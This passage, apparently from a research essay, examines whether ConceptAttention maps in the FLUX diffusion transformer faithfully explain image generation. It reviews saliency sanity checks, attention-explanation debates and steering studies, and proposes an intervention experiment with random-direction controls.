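A map might also help detect when a generator has left out something from the prompt, such as the dog in "a dog and a bicycle". The segmentation scores don't show that this works, because they mostly measure how well maps outline objects that are present. GramCol's 95% accuracy in choosing a patch doesn't show it either. GramCol always chooses a patch, so if the dog is missing, it may choose one on the bicycle and produce a clean outline of the bicycle labelled "dog".

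A checker for missing concepts would need a score that is comparable across pictures, such as the highest raw dot product for "dog", and a threshold chosen using images with and without dogs. Researchers could then compare its error rate with that of an ordinary object detector, which needs only the finished picture. Probes trained on the model's internal vectors are another option.

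## Do the maps explain how the image was generated?

When a concept map outlines the dog in a generated picture, it can support three claims:

- Location: the map marks where the dog is.
- Information: the model's internal vectors contain information about where the dog is.
- Use: the model used that information to draw the dog.

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what caused the model's output, so the maps' faithfulness depends on the claim about use. Helbling and colleagues introduce ConceptAttention as a response to the hidden "decision-making processes" that connect prompts to images, and they suggest using it to study the biases of image generators. Both aims require the same claim. But their tests compare the maps with hand-drawn outlines, and Baniecki and colleagues describe segmentation performance as a "proxy".

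### What each kind of evidence supports

A good segmentation score supports the claims about location and information. ConceptAttention has no trained parts of its own, so if its map shows the dog in the right place, the generator's vectors must contain the dog's position in a form that can be extracted with a dot product. The simplicity of the extraction matters because the pixels of a photograph also contain the dog's position.

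The score doesn't show that the rest of the network uses this information. Suppose in some block every dog patch has the output (3, 1), every grass patch has (0, 1), and the "dog" and "grass" concept vectors differ by (1, 0). The dot products with this difference are 3 and 0, so the map separates dog from grass perfectly. But if the block's output projection multiplied the first number by zero, dog and grass patches would both pass on (0, 1), and later layers would not receive the information that separates them. A real projection probably doesn't erase a direction completely, but it can shrink it, and later layers might not use it.

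| Evidence | Location | Information | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The map matches a hand-drawn outline | yes | yes | no |
| A trained classifier predicts from a word's vector whether the object appears | no | yes, about presence | no |
| Randomising the weights destroys the map | no | yes, shows that training matters | no |
| Changing the vectors behind the map changes the object in the picture | no | partly | yes |

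### The case against a causal reading

Concept tokens can't affect the image, so the concept vector for "dog" can't be a cause of the dog in it. *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) measures how much a text token contributes to the image tokens in each layer, and interprets the layers with high contributions as the places where the model produces the corresponding content. By this measure, a concept token contributes zero in every layer, because no image patch attends to it.

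Words that aren't in the prompt can get maps too. The image generated from the prompt "A man with flowers" has a map for "sky", although that word had no part in generating the image. The model may well represent sky internally, but the map can't show how the prompt led to it.

The benchmark images are photographs that the model didn't generate. DINO, which can't generate images, scores almost as high as ConceptAttention on ImageNet-Segmentation. Maps can therefore outline objects accurately even when there is no image generation to explain.

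Comparing a concept vector with the image is also somewhat circular, because the vector is largely a sample of that image. The comparison could work in any network that gives similar vectors to patches of the same object, whatever the network then does with them.

### How far the replies go

The best reply is that the patch outputs, the other half of the comparison, do affect the image. They feed into the next block, so changing them can change the image.

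But a map depends on only a small part of each output. With two concepts on the list, a patch's scores in one block depend only on its dot product with the difference between the two concept vectors. If $u$ is the direction of this difference, scaled to length one, we can split the output of patch $i$ into two parts:

$$o_i=(o_i\cdot u)\,u+r_i .$$

For each patch, the map uses only the number $o_i\cdot u$. The remainder $r_i$ covers the other 3,071 dimensions of the output, and the model could draw the dog using only those. Patch outputs do affect the picture, but this doesn't show that their component along $u$ does.

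A second reply is that all the weights come from the generator, so there is no separately trained decoder that could have learned to find dogs by itself. However, ConceptAttention takes the dot product of one attention output with another, which the generator never does.

Researchers can also take maps while the model is generating a picture, which answers the objection about photographs. Late in generation, the latent already contains a recognisable dog, so a map can find it much as it would in a photograph. A map from an early step could predict where the dog will appear, as *Stitch* found for one attention head in FLUX. This is better evidence, but the prediction can be correct even if the map's direction has no effect on the picture.

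### Lessons from older disputes about saliency

Researchers have argued about similar problems in image classifiers and language models for years. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained classifiers with random ones and checked whether the saliency maps changed. Some methods produced nearly the same maps even though the classifiers no longer worked. Maps from those methods could look convincing while revealing little about what the classifier had learned.

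ConceptAttention would fail one version of this test because its maps don't use the single-stream blocks of FLUX.1. Randomising those blocks would make the model's velocity prediction useless but leave the map of a photograph exactly the same. During generation, the first step's map would also stay the same, and later maps would change only because the latent had changed. The map therefore describes an intermediate stage of the computation and leaves out two thirds of the blocks that produce the picture.

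Randomising the weights of the dual-stream blocks would test the claim about information, but nobody seems to have published such a test. The maps might still keep some structure, because random matrices tend to preserve some of the similarity between vectors. Two patches of brown fur, for example, could still have similar outputs. A good test would therefore also check whether the maps for "dog" and "sofa" still differ, since a network with random weights might preserve outlines but no longer match them to words.

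Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) showed that uninformative, noisy maps can easily pass randomisation tests because they change whenever anything in the network does, so passing is weak evidence of faithfulness. They also showed that when only the upper layers are randomised, strong activations in the lower layers often still influence the output, so a reasonable explanation need not change completely.

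The dispute over attention weights began with text classifiers. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) found that very different attention weights could often produce nearly the same prediction. *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) replied that the existence of alternative weights doesn't show that the original ones were unimportant, and that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what an explanation is supposed to provide. Baniecki and colleagues consider this debate still central, but they also call attention "a practical tool for locating concepts in diffusion transformers", and locating a concept requires much less than explaining how the model drew it.

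In diffusion transformers, a map that outlines a concept more accurately does not necessarily reveal more about what caused the image. *Seg4Diff* shows that blurring the attention weights from image patches to prompt words can make images stop matching their prompts. A concept token has no such influence on the image, even when its map has a better outline.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) covers methods that divide a model's output among its inputs. It proves that, for sufficiently flexible models, methods with two common mathematical properties can be no better than random guessing at answering some questions about how the model responds to changed inputs. One property is that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output. ConceptAttention's scores don't, so the theorems don't apply to it directly.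 The paper's practical advice still applies, which is to choose a specific question and answer it by changing something and running the model again.

### Experiments that change attention outputs

Several researchers have made such changes in FLUX. Dalva, Venkatesh and Yanardag (2024), in *FluxSpace*, edit pictures by changing the attention outputs of image patches in FLUX.1-dev. To add glasses to a face, they compute each attention layer's output for the same patches with three texts: the original prompt, the edit "eyeglasses" and an empty prompt. They remove from the edit output whatever points in the same direction as the empty-prompt output, then add the rest to the original output:

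$$\hat o=o_{\text{prompt}}+\lambda\left(o_{\text{edit}}-\frac{o_{\text{edit}}\cdot o_{\text{empty}}}{\lVert o_{\text{empty}}\rVert^2}\,o_{\text{empty}}\right).$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the change. An optional mask, made from attention weights, limits the change to patches that respond strongly to the edit text.

In the example images from *FluxSpace*, raising $\lambda$ gradually strengthens a smile, so patch outputs influence the generated image. In a test with 60 images, *FluxSpace* preserved the original picture better than four other editing methods, though some of them matched the edit text better. Fifty people rated its edits at 4.19 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.34 for the next-best method.

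These results don't test concept maps directly. The added direction comes from running the model with an edit text, not from a concept vector, and the standard settings also change the pooled CLIP embedding. Dalva and colleagues compare their method with other editors, not with random changes of the same size. Their experiments make it plausible that a concept direction in the patch outputs affects the generated image, but a different experiment is needed to show this.

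*CASteer* (2025) comes closer to such an experiment, but in generators with cross-attention. It treats the dot product between a concept direction and the attention output at an image position as the amount of the concept there. When replacing one concept with another, it changes only the positions where this product is positive, so it uses a kind of concept map to choose where to intervene. Removing the measured amount of one concept and adding the same amount of another didn't always switch the concepts completely, and sometimes a stronger change was needed.

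### Removing a concept through the text tokens

For FLUX, the most detailed removal experiments change the text tokens instead of the patches. In *SHIFT*, Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov (2026) run the model on pairs of prompts with and without a concept, such as the cartoon dog Snoopy. They average the differences between the text vectors. During generation, they subtract the resulting direction from either the text tokens' attention outputs or the text vectors at the end of each dual-stream block.

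Steering works on FLUX.1-schnell both at the attention outputs and at the end of the block. The CLIP score between the pictures and the word "Snoopy" fell from 28.0 to 18.6 with steering at the attention outputs and to 18.7 with steering at the end of the block. Scores for other characters, such as Mickey and Pikachu, changed much less. In a test with 4,703 prompts, a detector found 612 exposed body parts without steering, 97 with the strongest steering at the attention outputs and 52 with the strongest steering at the end of the block.

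It is unclear how much changing the attention outputs reduces image quality. Konovalova and colleagues report an FID score of 33.9 in one place and 68.7 in another for what appears to be the same setting, with 122 detections. The unmodified model scored 31.6, and lower is better.

The attention output of a prompt word is the closest thing in normal generation to a concept vector. It affects the image because later patches draw on the updated word. *SHIFT* shows that a direction in such outputs can control whether an object appears, but it doesn't show which patches matter. Using these directions to remove glasses, hats and smiles also changed the rest of the picture, and these changes grew as the removal became more effective.

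The results for separate blocks and denoising steps are especially relevant to ConceptAttention. The table gives the CLIP score for Snoopy, and a lower score means more successful removal.

| Changes at the end of blocks | Denoising steps | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 28.0 |
| 0–6 | all four | 21.7 |
| 6–12 | all four | 24.9 |
| 12–18 | all four | 26.2 |
| All 19 | first two | 18.8 |
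| All 19 | last two | 26.5 |
| All 19 | all four | 18.7 |

Changing only the pooled CLIP embedding gave a score of 26.5. If the experiments in the table also included that change, as their matching scores suggest, the late blocks and late steps added almost nothing. Yet a linear classifier could use any block's text vectors at the first step to tell whether the prompt contained Snoopy, and it made no ranking errors on the 16 held-out samples. A classifier can therefore read information easily from a block even when changing that information there has little effect.

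ConceptAttention averages blocks 9 to 18, which include the range where changing the text vectors had the weakest effect. This doesn't prove that its maps are unfaithful, because the experiment changes only text vectors, while the maps also use patch outputs. The patches may already have received the relevant information from the text by the later blocks, and late changes have fewer dual-stream blocks left in which to take effect.

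*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) also supports the idea that control moves from text to image. It approximates the feed-forward networks of FLUX.1-schnell with sparse networks, whose individual features are easier to interpret, and traces how earlier features contribute to later ones. It reports that text features supplied 89.9% of the traced influence at the first denoising step and 5.4% at the fourth.

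Mazur and colleagues test the traced connections by strengthening or weakening features during generation. For ten of the experiments, annotators compared pairs of images without knowing which one the intervention had produced. Changing features chosen by tracing destroyed the object less often than changing the same number of features chosen because they were active together. Concept maps are closer to evidence that features are active together, since they show that a patch resembles a concept, not that one feature influences another. But the tracing is also limited, because it keeps the attention weights fixed and doesn't model the last three dual-stream blocks or any of the single-stream blocks.

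### A signal that an object is missing

Information that passes from the image to a word's representation can also influence what the model draws next. Baek, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, study images that leave out something from the prompt. They generate images with FLUX.1-dev from prompts such as "a photo of a car and a book" and use two vision models to label whether each object appears, keeping only the cases where the two agree.

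For each attention head, Baek and colleagues train a linear classifier, or probe, on the key vector of the object's word to predict whether the object will be in the finished image. Probes in the early layers perform close to chance, but the best one, in a middle layer, reaches 91.0% accuracy. The near-chance results suggest that the data contained roughly equal numbers of present and absent objects. Otherwise, a probe that always answered "present" could have been right about 90% of the time, because FLUX draws both objects in 81% of these images.

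The pattern makes sense because the word "car" gains information about the picture only gradually, from block to block. The probes' estimates also follow the picture as it develops, indicating at first that both objects are missing and then rising for each object as it becomes visible.

Baek and colleagues then test whether changing this signal affects the picture. For each head, they subtract the average key for objects that appeared from the average key for objects that didn't. Scaling this difference to length one gives an omission direction $\theta$. During the first 15 of 30 denoising steps, they add it to the key of the object's word:

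$$k_c\leftarrow k_c+\alpha\,\sigma\,\theta .$$

Here $\sigma$ is the usual spread of the keys along $\theta$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The intervention changes the 300 of 1,368 heads with the most accurate probes. Adding the "missing" direction makes the model more likely to draw the object.

The table shows the share of FLUX images that contained every requested object. The average covers prompts with two to six objects.

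| Change to the keys | Two objects | Six objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| Omission direction | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| Opposite direction | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Random direction | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.53 |

The opposite direction makes omissions much more common, which is good evidence that the direction matters. But random directions also reduce omissions, and with six objects they provide more than half of the improvement, so the learned direction is less important than it would have seemed without that control.

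Another test used 100 images in which FLUX had left out an object. Changing the key of the missing object's word made the object appear in 70% of cases, compared with 14% when the keys of words for objects already in the picture were changed. The effect therefore depends on which word's key is changed. The test didn't try changing the missing object's key in a random direction, so it can't show how much of the 70% depends on the direction chosen.

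Baek and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that the change makes the model more aware of the omission. A simpler explanation is that the change increases attention to the word. A patch with query $q_i$ originally gives the word the score $q_i\cdot k_c$, and the change adds $\alpha\sigma(q_i\cdot\theta)$. If the added term is positive for many patches, they give more weight to "car", and the model becomes more likely to draw a car. Increasing the word's attention scores directly by the same average amount would help distinguish the two explanations.

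Either way, the study provides causal evidence about prompt words, not about patch maps. Concept tokens collect information from the image much as prompt words do, but patches never use the concept tokens' keys, so changing those keys wouldn't change the image. The probe also gives one estimate for the whole picture, so it can help decide whether a car is missing, but it can't locate the car or show whether the patches on a "car" map helped generate it.

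The timing of the effect also matters, because a map from late in generation probably can't explain why an object is in the image. With two objects, changing the first five steps raised the success rate from 0.82 to 0.88, and changing the first 15 raised it to 0.92. Changing more steps brought no further gain, and the latent was still 78% noise after step 15. ConceptAttention's tests on photographs use 50% noise, and by that point the objects that will appear are usually fixed. A map from that stage could still help explain an object's shape or texture.

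### A direct test of the maps

A direct test would remove a concept from the outputs of the patches that its map marks and check whether the object disappears. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a useful example of how to design such a test in *D-Scope*, which studies other diffusion transformers, SANA and PixArt. They warn that interpreting a feature doesn't show that it can control generation, so they test control by adding the feature's direction to the patches of one object while keeping the prompt, starting noise and mask fixed. They then measure the intended change inside the mask separately from the unintended change outside it.

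A researcher could apply this design to ConceptAttention by generating a picture from "a dog on a sofa" and saving the maps, patch outputs and concept vectors at every block and step. The mapped patches would be those where "dog" scores highest. The researcher would then regenerate the picture from the same noise, changing the outputs of these patches before the output projection.

The choice of direction to remove matters because all concept vectors contain values from the same picture, so they may have a lot in common. Suppose the vectors are (5, 1) for "dog" and (5, −1) for "sofa", and a dog patch has the output (4, 1). Removing the output's component along the "dog" vector would damage almost any object, since it leaves only about (−0.04, 0.19) here. Removing its component along the difference between the two vectors, (0, 2), leaves (4, 0).

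The test should therefore use the difference between the "dog" vector and the average of the other concept vectors, scaled to length one. If $u$ is this direction and $m$ is the average of $o_j\cdot u$ over the unmapped patches, each mapped patch changes to

$$o_i'=o_i-(o_i\cdot u-m)\,u .$$

This gives the mapped patches the same average "dog" component as the background, which is less disruptive than setting it to zero.

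A fair control for concept removal moves each patch the same distance as the removal did, but in a random direction. Removing the patch's component along a random direction would change almost nothing, because in 3,072 dimensions such a direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.018 with any given vector. A second set of controls could use differences between real patch outputs, since a completely random vector may be unlike anything the model normally processes.

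The same changes should also be made to an equally large, connected region of unmapped patches, with each patch moved by the same distance as a mapped patch. This gives four conditions. Annotators who don't know which condition each image comes from can record how often the dog disappears. The numbers below are hypothetical.

| Mapped, concept direction | Mapped, random direction | Unmapped, concept direction | Unmapped, random direction | Interpretation |
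|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 15% | 8% | The model uses this direction in the mapped patches |
| 60% | 58% | 15% | 12% | Any large change to these patches destroys the dog |
| 60% | 10% | 58% | 8% | The direction matters, but the map doesn't show where |
| 8% | 7% | 6% | 7% | No evidence that the model uses the direction |

The first row would support faithfulness, and the second and third would count against it. The third result could occur if the change spreads through patch-to-patch attention and suppresses dogs everywhere. If the dog disappears from the mapped patches but reappears on the other side of the sofa, the annotators should record this separately. That result would support the claim about use, because the prompt still includes a dog and the model has only stopped drawing it in that place.

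The last row would be harder to interpret, because the model may have several copies of the same information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, distinguishes the parts of a model where information is easiest to read from those with the most causal influence, and notes that transformers can represent the same information in many components. If a researcher changes one block, the patches' running vectors still contain what earlier blocks added, and the prompt can supply "dog" again in the next block. A dog that still appears in the image after that change is therefore weak evidence against faithfulness. The evidence would be much stronger if the dog still appeared after changes to all 19 dual-stream blocks at every step, although the single-stream blocks could still restore some of the information.

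Replacing the dog with a cat would be more convincing than removing it, because damage to the patches can make a dog disappear but is unlikely to produce a well-drawn cat in the same place. The test would remove the "dog" component from the mapped patches and add an equally large "cat" component. A cat in the dog's position would show that these directions can affect what the model draws there. The reverse test would add the "dog" direction to an empty part of the sofa.

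Experiments should also vary the strength of the change. In one example from Xu and colleagues, doubling the strength brought no further improvement inside the mask but nearly doubled the change outside it. Almost any direction will ruin a picture at a high enough strength, so the concept direction should have its specific effect at strengths where random directions have little effect.

The same experiment could compare methods for making maps. If a ConceptAttention map, a raw attention map and a segmentation model's outline each select 100 patches, the most faithful selection is the one where removing the concept has the largest effect beyond that of a random change. If the scores within a map are also faithful, changing the 50 highest-scoring dog patches should affect the dog more than changing the 50 lowest-scoring ones. If both changes had the same effect, the map could still be a good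 outline, but its brightness wouldn't show which parts of the dog mattered more in generating it.
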